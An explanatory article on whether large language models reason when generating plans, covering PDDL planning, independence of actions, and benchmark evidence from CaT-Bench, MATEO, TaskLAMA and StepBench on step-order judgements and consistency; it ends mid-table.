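# Do large language models reason when they generate plans? Evidence from action-order sensitivity and executability

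## Actions, states and the two explanations of a correct plan

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that turns a given starting situation into one that meets a goal. Since about 2022, researchers have disputed whether LLMs plan by working out what each action requires and changes, or by writing sequences that resemble the plans in their training text. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues found in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model they tried, worked from start to finish. The strongest models of 2026 rival specialised planning programs, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp show in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025,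 revised 2026). Better scores alone do not settle the dispute, because a model can produce a correct plan in either way.

### States, actions and plans

A state is the set of facts true at one moment of a planning task. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end.

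Take two trucks and two packages, all at a depot. Package 1 has to reach the harbour in truck 1, and package 2 has to reach the airport in truck 2. Three actions deal with the first package:

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (load) | truck 1 at depot, package 1 at depot | package 1 in truck 1 | package 1 at depot |
| D1 (drive) | truck 1 at depot | truck 1 at harbour | truck 1 at depot |
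| U1 (unload) | truck 1 at harbour, package 1 in truck 1 | package 1 at harbour | package 1 in truck 1 |

L2, D2 and U2 do the same for truck 2, package 2 and the airport. The plan L1 D1 U1 L2 D2 U2 then runs through seven states:

| After | Truck 1 | Package 1 | Truck 2 | Package 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | depot | depot | depot | depot |
| L1 | depot | in truck 1 | depot | depot |
| D1 | harbour | in truck 1 | depot | depot |
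| U1 | harbour | harbour | depot | depot |
| L2 | harbour | harbour | depot | in truck 2 |
| D2 | harbour | harbour | airport | in truck 2 |
| U2 | harbour | harbour | airport | airport |

In every row, the preconditions of the next action hold, so the plan is executable. The last row also satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid. A plan can be executable without being valid. L1 D1 is executable, since the truck can load and leave, but it ends with package 1 still in the truck and package 2 still at the depot. A plan that starts with U1 fails at its first action, because truck 1 is empty and not at the harbour. D1 L1 fails at its second action, because the truck can drive off empty but cannot load the package after leaving.

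In that last case, L1 has to come before D1 because D1 removes a fact that L1 needs, namely that truck 1 is at the depot. D1 itself needs nothing that L1 provides. D1 has to come before U1 for the more familiar reason that it supplies a fact U1 needs. Both constraints apply to plans that use each of these six steps once. In a longer plan, truck 1 could drive back to the depot and load then.

Researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which the computer scientist Drew McDermott released in 1998 and which has become the standard in the field. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file describes the available kinds of action, with placeholders where particular objects will go. The task file names the objects, lists every fact that holds at the start and states the goal. The drive action looks like this, with a question mark before each placeholder:

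```
(:action drive
 :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
 :precondition (at ?t ?from)
 :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

Filling the placeholders with truck 1, the depot and the harbour gives D1. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011; first published in 2003) follows McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice", so the files describe how the world behaves and give no hints about how to find a plan.

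A classical planner is a program that reads the two files and searches for a valid plan. "Classical" refers to the simplest setting, in which the starting state is known, the effects of every action are certain and nothing changes unless an action changes it. *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1997) introduced a classical planner called Graphplan. It works out which facts could hold after one round of actions, after two rounds and so on, then searches backwards through these layers from the goal. For the two trucks, it would return a plan with three rounds (load both, drive both, unload both) and leave the order within each round open. Graphplan is sound, meaning every plan it returns is valid, and complete, meaning it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. A language model has neither guarantee, so its plans need to be checked.

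The usual validator for checking plans is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). The 2002 planning competition used it to check several thousand entries. For a plain sequence of actions, VAL tracks the state as in the table above. It starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, tests the preconditions, removes the facts that the action makes false, and adds the facts that it makes true. After the last action, it checks whether the state satisfies the goal. VAL doesn't need a reference plan for comparison, which matters a good deal when steps can be done in a different order.

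### Which steps can trade places

Write pre(a) for the facts that action a needs, add(a) for those it makes true and del(a) for those it makes false. Actions a and b are independent when four overlaps are empty:

- pre(a) ∩ (add(b) ∪ del(b)) = ∅
- pre(b) ∩ (add(a) ∪ del(a)) = ∅
- add(a) ∩ del(b) = ∅
- add(b) ∩ del(a) = ∅

In words, neither action adds or deletes a fact that the other needs, and neither deletes a fact that the other adds. Fox and Long use this test, with extra clauses for numbers, to decide which actions may happen at the same moment, and *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) gives it in the four-part form above. L1 and L2 pass, and so does any pair of one action for truck 1 and one for truck 2, because the two trucks share no facts.

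Blum and Furst use a shorter test, in which two actions interfere if one deletes a precondition or an added effect of the other. D1 and U1 pass this test because neither deletes anything the other needs or adds, but U1 still cannot go before D1. The test is safe inside Graphplan because the preconditions of all the actions in a round must hold before the round starts. For steps in a row, the test must also check whether one action supplies what the other needs.

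Suppose now that a and b are independent neighbours in an executable plan, a first. The preconditions of b hold after a. Since a neither adds nor deletes any of them, they held before a as well, so b can go first. Since b leaves the preconditions of a alone, a can follow. As for the result, no fact exists that one action makes true and the other makes false, so both orders lead from a state s to the same state:

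(s \ (del(a) ∪ del(b))) ∪ add(a) ∪ add(b)

The rest of the plan starts from that state and runs exactly as before. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2011) show in *Theory and Algorithms for Partial Order Based Reduction in Planning* how a chain of such exchanges can move an action to the front of a plan without changing the plan's final state, so a planner can search one order and skip the others.

For the two trucks, the exchanges can produce every sequence that keeps L1, D1, U1 in that order and L2, D2, U2 in that order. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 such sequences, one for each way of assigning three of the six positions to truck 1. All 20 are valid, and no other arrangement of the six actions is executable. Six actions have 720 arrangements, so a random shuffle gives a valid plan one time in 36. A grader who compared answers with a single reference plan would reject 19 of the 20 valid plans.

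The argument applies only to adjacent actions. L1 and L2 are independent, but swapping them in L1 D1 U1 L2 D2 U2 gives L2 D1 U1 L1 D2 U2, which fails at the third action because truck 1 reaches the harbour empty. Swapping two distant actions therefore requires checking the actions between them.

The definition is also conservative. Fox and Long give the example of one action that needs p or q and another that needs p and deletes it. When p and q both hold, the actions can run in either order, yet the pair fails the test. The label "independent" is therefore reliable, but sometimes a pair is labelled "not independent" only because the test could not rule out a conflict.

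In some tasks, no two neighbouring steps can be exchanged. Blocksworld, a well-known practice domain in planning, has a single robot arm that moves blocks between a table and stacks. Picking up a block from the table or unstacking it from another block requires a free hand and fills it, while putting a block down or stacking it requires a full hand and frees it, as the precondition and effect lists in the lecture slides of Bacchus and Lesperance (2011) show. Every executable plan therefore alternates between grasping and releasing. If the hand is free before two neighbouring steps, swapping them would make the arm release a block it does not hold, and if the hand is full, swapping them would make it grasp a block with a full hand. Larger units can still be reordered. For example, a robot building two separate towers may finish either first, provided that each grasp stays paired with its release.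 A test that swaps neighbouring steps therefore has no valid swaps to use in one-armed Blocksworld, while two-truck tasks offer many.

### Two ways to arrive at a correct plan

Suppose a model receives the two-truck task and answers L1 D1 U1 L2 D2 U2. One explanation is derivation, meaning that the model worked out, in its written reasoning or its internal computation, which facts each action needs and changes, and ordered the actions accordingly. The other is a surface pattern, a regularity of wording, names or position that can guide an answer without regard to preconditions and effects. Many texts about deliveries follow the order "load, drive, unload", and the task file mentions truck 1 before truck 2. Those two regularities are enough to produce the plan, and VAL would pass it.

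Kambhampati, in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), makes the best-known case that correct plans come from surface patterns. He argues that a language model performs "approximate retrieval". It rebuilds a likely continuation word by word rather than looking up a stored answer as a database would, so the result can be new without having been derived. He distinguishes knowing about actions from assembling them into an executable plan, and thinks that models are good at the first. He argues that many reports of planning ability concern tasks like wedding planning, where nobody executes the plan as written and the steps rarely interfere with each other. He compares the difficulty of telling reasoning from retrieval to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates' answers may have revealed some analytical skill, but a good answer mostly shows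 that the candidate has read a preparation book now that such books cover the question.

So the evidence has to come from cases where derivation and surface patterns lead to different behaviour.

If a model derives its plans by keeping track of which facts hold, **reordering** actions should not affect how it continues when the resulting state is the same. It should accept the same continuations after L1 L2 as after L2 L1, for example. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) measures whether a model treats two action sequences that end in the same state as equivalent, and whether it distinguishes sequences that end in different states. A model that follows surface patterns should do better with orders that resemble its training text. It should therefore handle L1 D1 U1 L2 D2 U2, which reads like a delivery report, better than L2 L1 D1 D2 U2 U1, which is equally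 valid but doesn't resemble any particular kind of text.

**Consistency** is whether a model gives the same answer to differently worded questions about the same constraint, such as "Must L1 happen before D1?" and "Must D1 happen after L1?" A model that derives its answer should answer both the same way, but one that follows wording may not, because "before" and "after" are different cues. Consistency is informative only alongside accuracy, since a model that says yes to everything is also consistent.

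The position of the **first error** in a plan can help show whether a model derived the plan or recited it. If package 1 starts in truck 1, the first delivery needs only D1 U1, and L1 is impossible because the package is not at the depot. A model that derives its plan opens with D1, while one that recites the delivery script opens with L1 and fails at once. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a systematic search for valid action sequences after which a model predicts an invalid next action. Finding one such sequence proves that the model is not sound, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is.

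A model that derives its plan can also make occasional mistakes in tracking the state. If it updates the state correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes a six-action plan without a mistake 94% of the time, but a hundred-action plan only 37% of the time. Many failed long plans would therefore fit both explanations. Errors concentrated where the usual script and the actual state disagree suggest a surface pattern, while errors that become more likely as plans grow longer look more like the model losing track of the state.

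Kambhampati relies on a renaming test, which replaces words such as "truck", "load" and "depot" with random strings throughout but leaves every precondition and effect in place. Classical planners perform just as well after renaming. A model that derives its plans from the files should too, whereas one that depends on familiar words should do much worse. A drop in performance shows that the names were helping, but not that the model relied on them entirely, because unfamiliar labels could also make a real derivation harder to carry out.

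Human performance is a useful check on how strictly to read these predictions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. Both groups did well when asked whether soup on a stove got warmer or colder after somebody turned the stove on. Both often went wrong when the soup was on the table instead, where the stove has no effect on it. People averaged 71% over the whole set. If one content-driven error ruled out reasoning, most of the participants would not count as reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. They add that inconsistent answers alone cannot establish this, because someone may have an abstract rule and fail to apply it, and that content-sensitive machinery could also produce behaviour that looks rule-governed.

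### A working definition of reasoning

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) finds that most dictionary-style definitions of reasoning come down to thinking about something logically and systematically, which nobody can measure. It proposes two measurable quantities instead. The first is how much the model's probabilities for what comes next differ between a prompt x and t(x), the same prompt after a change that preserves its logic. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes, should be no more than a small amount ε. The second is the probability the model gives to a conclusion y when a rule of inference leads from x to y. This should be at least 1 − δ, with δ small.

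Højer does not think that passing would amount to reasoning. He thinks it would show that the model's predictions are stable, and he prefers to call the process inference. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that a system is doing some kind of reasoning if it behaves as people do when they think a problem through. The same measurements can be used for planning without settling which word is right. A model reasons about a planning task to the degree that its plans and answers follow the task's preconditions, effects, initial state and goal. They change when a change in any of these requires it, and they stay equivalent when only the names, the wording or the order of independent steps changes.

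"Equivalent" allows any of the 20 orders, as well as a renamed plan that becomes valid once the names are translated back. Both halves of the definition are needed. The model that always answers yes is perfectly stable but fails the first half. The definition doesn't cover what happens inside the model, so a pattern matcher would pass if its patterns tracked preconditions and effects in every case. Kambhampati's side will find that too generous, but the definition has the advantage that an experiment can show a model doesn't meet it.

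The definition is stated in terms of degree because a single plan can draw on both derivation and surface patterns. A model might recall "load, drive, unload" as a draft, test each step against the current state, and drop L1 because the package is already aboard. Even Kambhampati allows that a hunch can be part of reasoning if the system can then establish from first principles that it is right. Studdiford and Lupyan found that some units inside language models respond to the abstract structure of a scenario and others to its particular content. A model's ability can also be uneven across a task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, separate judging single actions and their immediate results from working out which facts a task can ever bring about, and find that strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. A model could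 get every precondition of L2, D2 and U2 right and still fail to detect that package 2 can never arrive in a task where the road to the airport is missing.

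## Asking whether one step must come before another

A simple way to test whether a model can identify what each action needs is to show it a plan and ask whether one step has to come before another. The model can answer if it has inferred the steps' preconditions and effects, but it has to guess if it has learned only how such plans usually read. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind built from cooking recipes.

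### From recipe graphs to yes-or-no questions

The recipes come from the English Recipe Flow Graph Corpus, whose annotators marked which steps of each recipe build on which others. This turns a recipe into a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that build on it. Lal and colleagues count two steps as dependent if following the arrows from one leads to the other. Otherwise, a cook can do them in either order and end up with the same dish.

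The two-truck task would give two separate chains, L1 → D1 → U1 and L2 → D2 → U2. L1 and U1 are dependent because a path leads from one to the other. In a recipe for strawberry shortcakes, placing the dough on the baking tray and moving the cakes to a wire rack are dependent in the same way, through the baking step between them.

For a pair of steps i and j, with i earlier in the recipe, the model gets two questions, "Must step i happen before step j?" and "Must step j happen after step i?" Both answers should be yes if the steps are dependent and no if they are independent. Independent pairs outnumbered dependent ones, so Lal and colleagues dropped some of them, leaving 1,420 questions about each kind of pair, 2,840 in all, from 57 recipes. Another 1,420 questions repeat the independent ones with the two steps swapped in the recipe. These bring the total to 4,260, but they are used to measure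 consistency and are not included in the accuracy results.

### Scores of the 2024 models

The published figure is the average of two F1 scores, one for yes answers and one for no answers. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model was right when it gave that answer) and recall (how often it gave that answer when it should have). Random guessing gives 0.5.

Nine models answered without seeing any worked examples. When they gave only a yes or no, they scored between 0.49 and 0.60. When they also explained their answer after giving it, seven of the nine improved, and the best reached 0.73. The table compares four of the models with a hypothetical model that always says yes. "Dependent" and "independent" give the share of each kind of question the model got right.

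| Model | Answer only: dependent | Independent | F1 | With explanation: dependent | Independent | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 69% | 0.59 | 71% | 45% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 19% | 0.49 | 86% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 46% | 0.60 | 97% | 44% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 37% | 0.55 | 93% | 54% | 0.73 |
| Always yes | 100% | 0% | 0.33 | | | |

Even without explanations, giving GPT-4o five worked examples chosen for their similarity to the question raised its score from 0.49 to 0.68. Asking it the same question several times and taking the majority answer made no difference. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, released just before the paper, scored highest at 0.80. Each run with it cost $32, and Lal and colleagues did not test it further.

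All of these models are now more than two years old, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern in their mistakes is of more lasting interest.

### The lean towards "yes"

GPT-4o, answering without explanation, was right about 92% of the dependent pairs and 19% of the independent ones. It wrongly answered yes for the other 81% of independent pairs, so it could barely tell the two kinds apart.

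The lean also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the newer GPT-4o by 0.10 in F1, but by only about four percentage points in plain accuracy (59.5% against 55.5%). The F1 average falls sharply when a model favors one answer. The made-up model gets half the questions right and still scores only 0.33. Much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent advantage came from spreading its answers more evenly.

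Lal and colleagues suspect that the models used position as a cue, treating a step printed earlier as a requirement for a step printed later. That would be a surface pattern in the sense used here. The test allows for it because every question in the main set follows the printed order, so a model can always say yes without contradicting that order. The results for distant steps also support this explanation. When two independent steps were far apart in the recipe, models usually recognised only about 20% of such pairs as independent. Assuming that the end of a recipe depends on its beginning is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it worked poorly for these recipes because independent pairs were more common than dependent ones.

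The ambiguity of "must" may also be part of the problem. Someone who asks whether step 8 must happen before step 10 might only want to know whether to follow the recipe as printed, in which case "yes" is the safe answer. Worked examples make the intended meaning clear, which could explain the large gain from only five of them. But the examples could also have taught GPT-4o to answer "no" more often without teaching it when "no" is correct.

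Better models were less biased toward calling steps dependent. For example, o1-preview had an F1 of 0.83 on dependent pairs and 0.76 on independent ones. *ISO-Bench* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025) tests a version with pictures, in which the model sees a photograph of one step and the text of two to four others, and must decide whether the pictured step comes before or after them. OpenAI's o4-mini got 73% of the dependent cases right and 46% of the independent ones. The larger o3 got 61% of each, so it showed no such bias, but its F1 was only 0.62. Humans scored 0.98 on a random sample of 200 questions. Misread pictures account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Of 100 wrong answers from GPT-4o and o3, Sadana and colleagues attributed 62% to a missed precondition or effect, 16% to mistaking the pictured step for another, and 8% to misidentified objects.

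### Wrong answers and persuasive explanations

Lal and colleagues read 50 explanations that GPT-4o had given for incorrect answers in the text version. In 40% of them, it had missed a dependency that runs through intermediate steps. For example, when asked whether cooling the shortcakes must come after mixing the flour, sugar and baking powder, it replied that cooling does not depend on the flour mixture. But the cakes must be baked before they can cool, and baking them requires dough made from that mixture. In another 20%, GPT-4o overlooked an effect of the earlier step, and in 18% it overlooked a precondition of the later one. In the rest, it discussed a different step.

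These categories do not fit well with GPT-4o's tendency to answer yes. As Lal and colleagues describe them, missed chains, effects and preconditions are all failures to see a dependency, and together they make up 78% of the sample. But the accuracy figures for GPT-4o with explanations suggest that about three in four of its wrong answers make the opposite mistake, seeing a dependency that does not exist. The 50 explanations are therefore good evidence of how GPT-4o loses track of a chain of steps, but much weaker evidence of why it invents dependencies, which it did more often.

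Crowdworkers also rated four models' explanations on 480 questions, half about dependent steps and half about independent ones. Three people scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for whether it was valid and covered what the question required. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro all averaged about 3.8, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B averaged 3.3. When Lal and colleagues counted an explanation as zero if its yes-or-no answer was wrong, the averages fell to between 2.7 and 2.9 for the three larger models and to 1.9 for Llama.

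The size of the drop implies that, if GPT-4o was right as often on these 480 questions as on the full set, raters gave its explanations about 4.1 on average when its answer was right and 3.2 when it was wrong. A rating of 3 means "neither agree nor disagree", so on average the raters slightly agreed with its explanations for wrong answers. A fluent explanation of why one step depends on another is therefore weak evidence that the model has the dependency right.

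### Letting the model answer "independent"

Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi (2026), in *MATEO*, designed a test that is harder to pass by following the order in which steps appear. They took 300 recipes from an Italian cooking website, where each step has a text and a photograph, and paid 54 crowdworkers to draw the recipes' dependency graphs. A model sees two steps, A and B, without the rest of the recipe. It is asked whether A must come before B, whether A must come after B, and whether the two can run in parallel. Its response counts only if it says yes to exactly one of these questions. Then A and B are swapped and the model answers again. It earns credit for the pair only if it is right both times, which means changing "before" to "after" or vice versa, unless the steps can run in parallel, in which case its answer should stay the same.

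Given only the questions, the six models did very badly. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 0.29, and most of the others scored below 0.2. Instructions that defined the three relations raised several models' scores a lot. The best result was 0.74, from GPT-5.1 when it wrote out what each step needs and produces and then reviewed its answer. The next best results were 0.69 for InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, after training on the task, and 0.68 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B with worked examples.

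The test set has 1,573 independent pairs and 993 dependent ones. If each pair counts once, a program that always answered "independent" would score 0.61, because it would get every independent pair right in both orders. The models recognised many real dependencies, but 0.68 is less impressive next to that baseline. The GPT-5.1 score comes from a fifth of the test set, and Roccabruna and colleagues had switched off the model's internal reasoning so that it would follow their format. The score probably understates what GPT-5.1 could do at the time, and it is weak evidence about the stronger models released since.

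MATEO helps explain why models lean towards dependence. On independent pairs, the F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 0.21 with the bare questions to 0.79 when the instructions defined the terms, and that of GPT-5.1 rose from 0.39 to 0.79, so much of the lean seems to have come from how the models interpreted the question. The bare wording invites a literal reading, and one cook can hardly add the celery and the carrots in parallel, even though either can go in first. "After" remained difficult. When Qwen reasoned in writing about preconditions and effects, it reached 0.79 on "before" but only 0.42 on "after", although these are the same pairs of steps in reverse. A model that derives the dependency should score about the same whichever step it reads first. The position cue therefore looks real, even if it explains less of the CaT-Bench results than Lal and colleagues supposed.

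MATEO counts two steps as dependent only if a single arrow joins them, so it leaves out the chains of steps on which GPT-4o often went wrong.

### Does poor judgement mean poor planning?

A model that cannot say which steps depend on which may still be able to plan. In *TaskLAMA* (Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues, 2023), annotators wrote out the steps for 1,612 everyday tasks, such as installing a light switch or planning a wedding in Italy, and other annotators marked which steps depended on which. A language model then wrote its own steps for the test tasks, and these matched the human ones much better than lists the researchers had assembled from search queries did. But when given two of the human-written steps and asked whether one should come before the other, the model was right only 47.5% of the time, or 49.6% with written reasoning. Always answering "no dependency" would have scored 53.8%.

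The order in which the model wrote its steps matched the human graph better than its answers about which step must come first. Yuan and colleagues measured the word overlap between each step's immediate predecessors and those in the human graph. A simple chain, in which each step in the model's list depends on the one before it, scored 18.3. A graph built from the model's judgements about pairs of the same steps scored 13.6.

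Yuan and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a string of numbers to place in front of the question. Accuracy on the human-written pairs rose to 78.6%, which suggests that the model had usable knowledge about dependencies that a plain question did not bring out. Some of the gain may come from learning how these annotators liked to draw their graphs, but not from having seen the same tasks, because the researchers kept similar tasks in the same split.

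GPT-4o mini shows the same gap across two studies. On CaT-Bench, which tests whether one step must come before another, it scored 0.50 when it gave only an answer. In *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, Anika and Miah (2025) asked it to restore the order of recipes with six to eight shuffled steps. Its Kendall's tau, the share of step pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.89, so about 94% of pairs were in the right order. However, Anika and Miah had used a language model to filter out recipes with interchangeable steps, so GPT-4o mini had to know which step came first but never had to recognise that two steps could go in either order.

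A model can reproduce the usual order of steps without identifying the reasons for it, and for many purposes the usual order is enough. A cook who fries onions before adding stock only because every recipe does so will still make good soup. The reasons matter when the plan has to change, for instance when two cooks share the work, an ingredient arrives late, or a package is already in the truck. Failure on CaT-Bench therefore suggests trouble with adapting plans more than with writing standard ones.

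Lal and colleagues relate their test to an argument by West and colleagues (2024) that models can produce expert-like output without a matching ability to understand it. On that view, models write well-ordered plans by following surface patterns, and their wrong answers about step order show that they don't understand it. The opposite view is that models use knowledge of step order when they write a plan but have trouble using it to answer questions, much as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The gains from prompt tuning, worked examples and clearer instructions somewhat favour the second view, but they do not settle the matter, since a model that reaches 79% after tuning still gets about one pair in five wrong.

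The recipes are another weak point in the inference. *FABLE* (2025), a set of questions about how things pass from step to step in a procedure, builds its graphs for formal plans directly from the declared preconditions and effects, but recipes first need a domain-specific parser. Recipes leave most preconditions unstated, and readers fill them in differently. According to a model answer in the instructions for Lal and colleagues' raters, the mint in a rhubarb cordial need not go in before serving because somebody can add the decoration later, though a stricter cook might disagree. Even the paper's example of independence is doubtful. It treats "beat cream until it begins to thicken" and "add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form" as unrelated because the sugar supposedly belongs to the dough. But cream forms stiff peaks and dough does not, so the sugar step almost certainly continues the cream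 step.

How much this matters depends on how well people agree with the labels, and the evidence is mixed. Humans scored 0.98 on ISO-Bench, which suggests that the labels are easy to recover. But when Roccabruna and colleagues piloted their qualification test on 25 crowdworkers, a score of 65% was enough to reach the top quarter. Drawing a whole graph is harder than answering one question about it, but some of the models' errors on recipes surely reflect disagreements that people also have.

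More recently, *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ordering and planning on the same 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. According to a smaller model trained to judge the plans, 92.1% of those written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, had no critical failure. When given the steps of a procedure in shuffled order, GPT-5.6 Sol restored the original order for only 63.0% of procedures. This rate fell from 86.8% for procedures with two steps to 33.1% for those with nine or more.

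The two percentages are closer than they look. The judge accepts plans whose steps come in a different order if the necessary actions are there, but only the original order counts as correct in the ordering task. For the two trucks, a planner that knew every dependency and chose at random among the 20 valid orders would match the original one time in 20. Matching it more often would require knowing how people usually order such steps when they write them down, which is closer to a surface pattern than to an understanding of preconditions.

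Across 14 model configurations, the ordering score and the share of valid plans had a rank correlation of 0.96. This may not show that poor judgement about order leads to poor planning, because the other four tasks in StepBench, such as spotting a wrong step or choosing the last one, correlated with plan validity almost as strongly (0.85 to 0.95). The models range from ones small enough for a laptop to GPT-5.6 Sol, and generally stronger models probably do better at everything. Two versions of the small model Qwen3 4B restored the order of similar shares of procedures (38.0% and 35.2%), but 11.2% of the first version's plans were valid, compared with 57.3% of the second's. Rahmani and colleagues caution that the correlation holds between models, and that success at ordering the steps of one procedure does not mean the model can write a valid plan for it.

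## Swapping independent steps and rewording the question

A model that leans towards "yes" gets most dependent pairs right without working out what either step requires. One way to test whether its answers rest on more than this bias is to ask again in a form that shouldn't change the answer. For CaT-Bench, Lal and colleagues did this by rewording the question and by swapping independent steps in the recipe.

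### The two checks

Temporal consistency (TC) is the share of the 1,420 step pairs for which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, to the "before" and "after" wordings of a question. In the shortcake recipe, for example, one such pair of wordings is "Must step 8 happen before step 10?" and "Must step 10 happen after step 8?"

Order contrastive consistency (OCC) is the share of questions that a model answers the same way before and after two steps are swapped. It covers only the 1,420 questions about pairs labelled independent. Lal and colleagues swap the two steps, leave the rest of the recipe unchanged and repeat the question. In their example, step 7 is "Add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form" and step 12 is "In mixing bowl, beat cream until it begins to thicken". The question is "Must step 12 happen after step 7?", and the expected answer is no because the sugar goes into the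 dough and the cream into the filling. After the swap, beating the cream is step 7 and adding the sugar is step 12, but the wording of the question and the expected answer stay the same.

Swapping the steps doesn't change the step numbers in the question, so the repeated question is about the opposite constraint. The original question is whether the cream has to wait for the sugar, and the repeated one is whether the sugar has to wait for the cream. If the steps are independent, the answer to both is no. But OCC also gives credit for two yeses, which taken literally would mean that each step has to wait for the other.

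### What simple habits would score

The table shows how five ways of answering would do, assuming that the recipes print their steps in the usual order.

| How the model answers | Accuracy | TC | OCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always yes | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The lower step number must come first | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The usual recipe order is compulsory | 50% | 100% | 0% |
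| By tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lal and colleagues introduced the swap to test whether a model uses the order of the steps as a heuristic. But a model that used only this heuristic would get a perfect score, because every question asks whether the lower-numbered step has to come first, both before and after the swap.

The swap catches a model that relies on the order in which recipes usually mention things. Such a model answers yes to the original question, which follows the usual order, and no after the swap, when the question reverses that order. However, OCC cannot distinguish this habit from a consistent mistake about the recipe. For example, flour and ground almonds can go into a cake mix in either order. A model that wrongly treats the flour as having to go in first would answer yes when the flour comes first in the recipe and no when the almonds do. It would lose credit for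 inconsistency, even though both answers follow from the same mistake.

Chance agreement is a further complication. If a model says yes to a share p of the questions, and its two answers to a pair of questions have nothing to do with each other, they will still agree

p² + (1 − p)²

of the time. The first term is the chance of two yeses and the second the chance of two noes. The sum is 50% when p is 0.5 and 82% when p is 0.9, so a strong lean in either direction looks like consistency.

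### Consistency scores compared with chance

When the models gave only an answer, GPT-4o scored 79.86% on TC and 47.96% on OCC, while Llama 3 8B scored 60.42% on TC and 83.87% on OCC. Lal and colleagues write that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the least robust model on OCC, but in their table GPT-4o has the lowest score, about ten points below Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The next table compares some of these scores with the TC that unrelated answers would produce. The "yes" rates follow from the published accuracy on dependent and independent pairs or, for o1-preview, from its two F1 scores.

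| Model | "Yes" rate | TC from unrelated answers | Actual TC | OCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer only | 41% | 52% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 87% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 65% | 54% | 67% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | 65% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with explanation | 77% | 64% | 77% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with explanation | 70% | 58% | 80% | 60% |
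| Llama 3 8B, answer only | 81% | 69% | 60% | 84% |
| o1-preview | 67% | 56% | 85% | not published |

GPT-4o said yes so often that its answers to the two wordings would have agreed 77% of the time even if they were unrelated, so its TC of 80% is three points above chance. o1-preview's TC is only five points higher than GPT-4o's, but it is 29 points above chance, so its answers to the two wordings were much more closely connected.

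Measured against chance, GPT-4o's answers to the two wordings appear to fit together better when it writes out an explanation or its reasoning. Lal and colleagues were surprised that explaining an answer made most models less consistent, and GPT-4o's TC fell from 80% to 67%. That drop seems mostly to reflect fewer "yes" answers, since its margin over chance grew from about 3 points to 13. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its TC was 84%, against an expected 72%.

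The published figures also imply that GPT-4o answered no to both wordings, the correct response for an independent pair, for at most about 7% of independent pairs. It answered no to 8% of the questions about dependent pairs and 19% of those about independent pairs. Half the pairs are of each kind and each pair has two questions, so this averages 0.27 "no" answers per pair. Pairs with one yes and one no made up 20% of the total and account for 0.20 of that average. The remaining 0.07 must come from pairs with two "no" answers, which were therefore about 3.4% of all pairs. If all of these were independent, they would make up about 7% of the independent pairs.

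Llama 3 8B did even worse, averaging 0.39 noes per pair. About 40% of its pairs had one yes and one no, which accounts for all the noes, though rounding leaves room for about three pairs out of 1,420 with two. Almost every time Llama correctly said that one step did not have to come before another, it contradicted itself when the wording changed. The simplest explanation is that one of the two wordings nearly always drew a yes. Lal and colleagues describe Llama as the most robust model on OCC, but it got only 23% of the independent pairs right in the original order, so at least 61 of its 84 OCC points must come from saying yes twice.

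Random variation in the answers probably doesn't explain these inconsistencies. Lal and colleagues set the models to always pick the most likely next token. When they instead sampled three or five answers from GPT-4o and took the majority, its TC stayed between 78% and 80% and its OCC between 45% and 49%. Asking the same question twice would have been a more direct check, because commercial models can vary a little even when set to pick the most likely token.

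### Why GPT-4o changed its answers

GPT-4o changed its answer after the swap for 52% of the questions about independent pairs. It had said no to only 19% of them in the original order, so at most 19% can have changed from no to yes. The other 33% or more must have changed from yes to no. The same reasoning limits all four combinations:

| Original answer | Answer after the swap | Share of questions |
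|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 29–48% |
| Yes | No | 33–52% |
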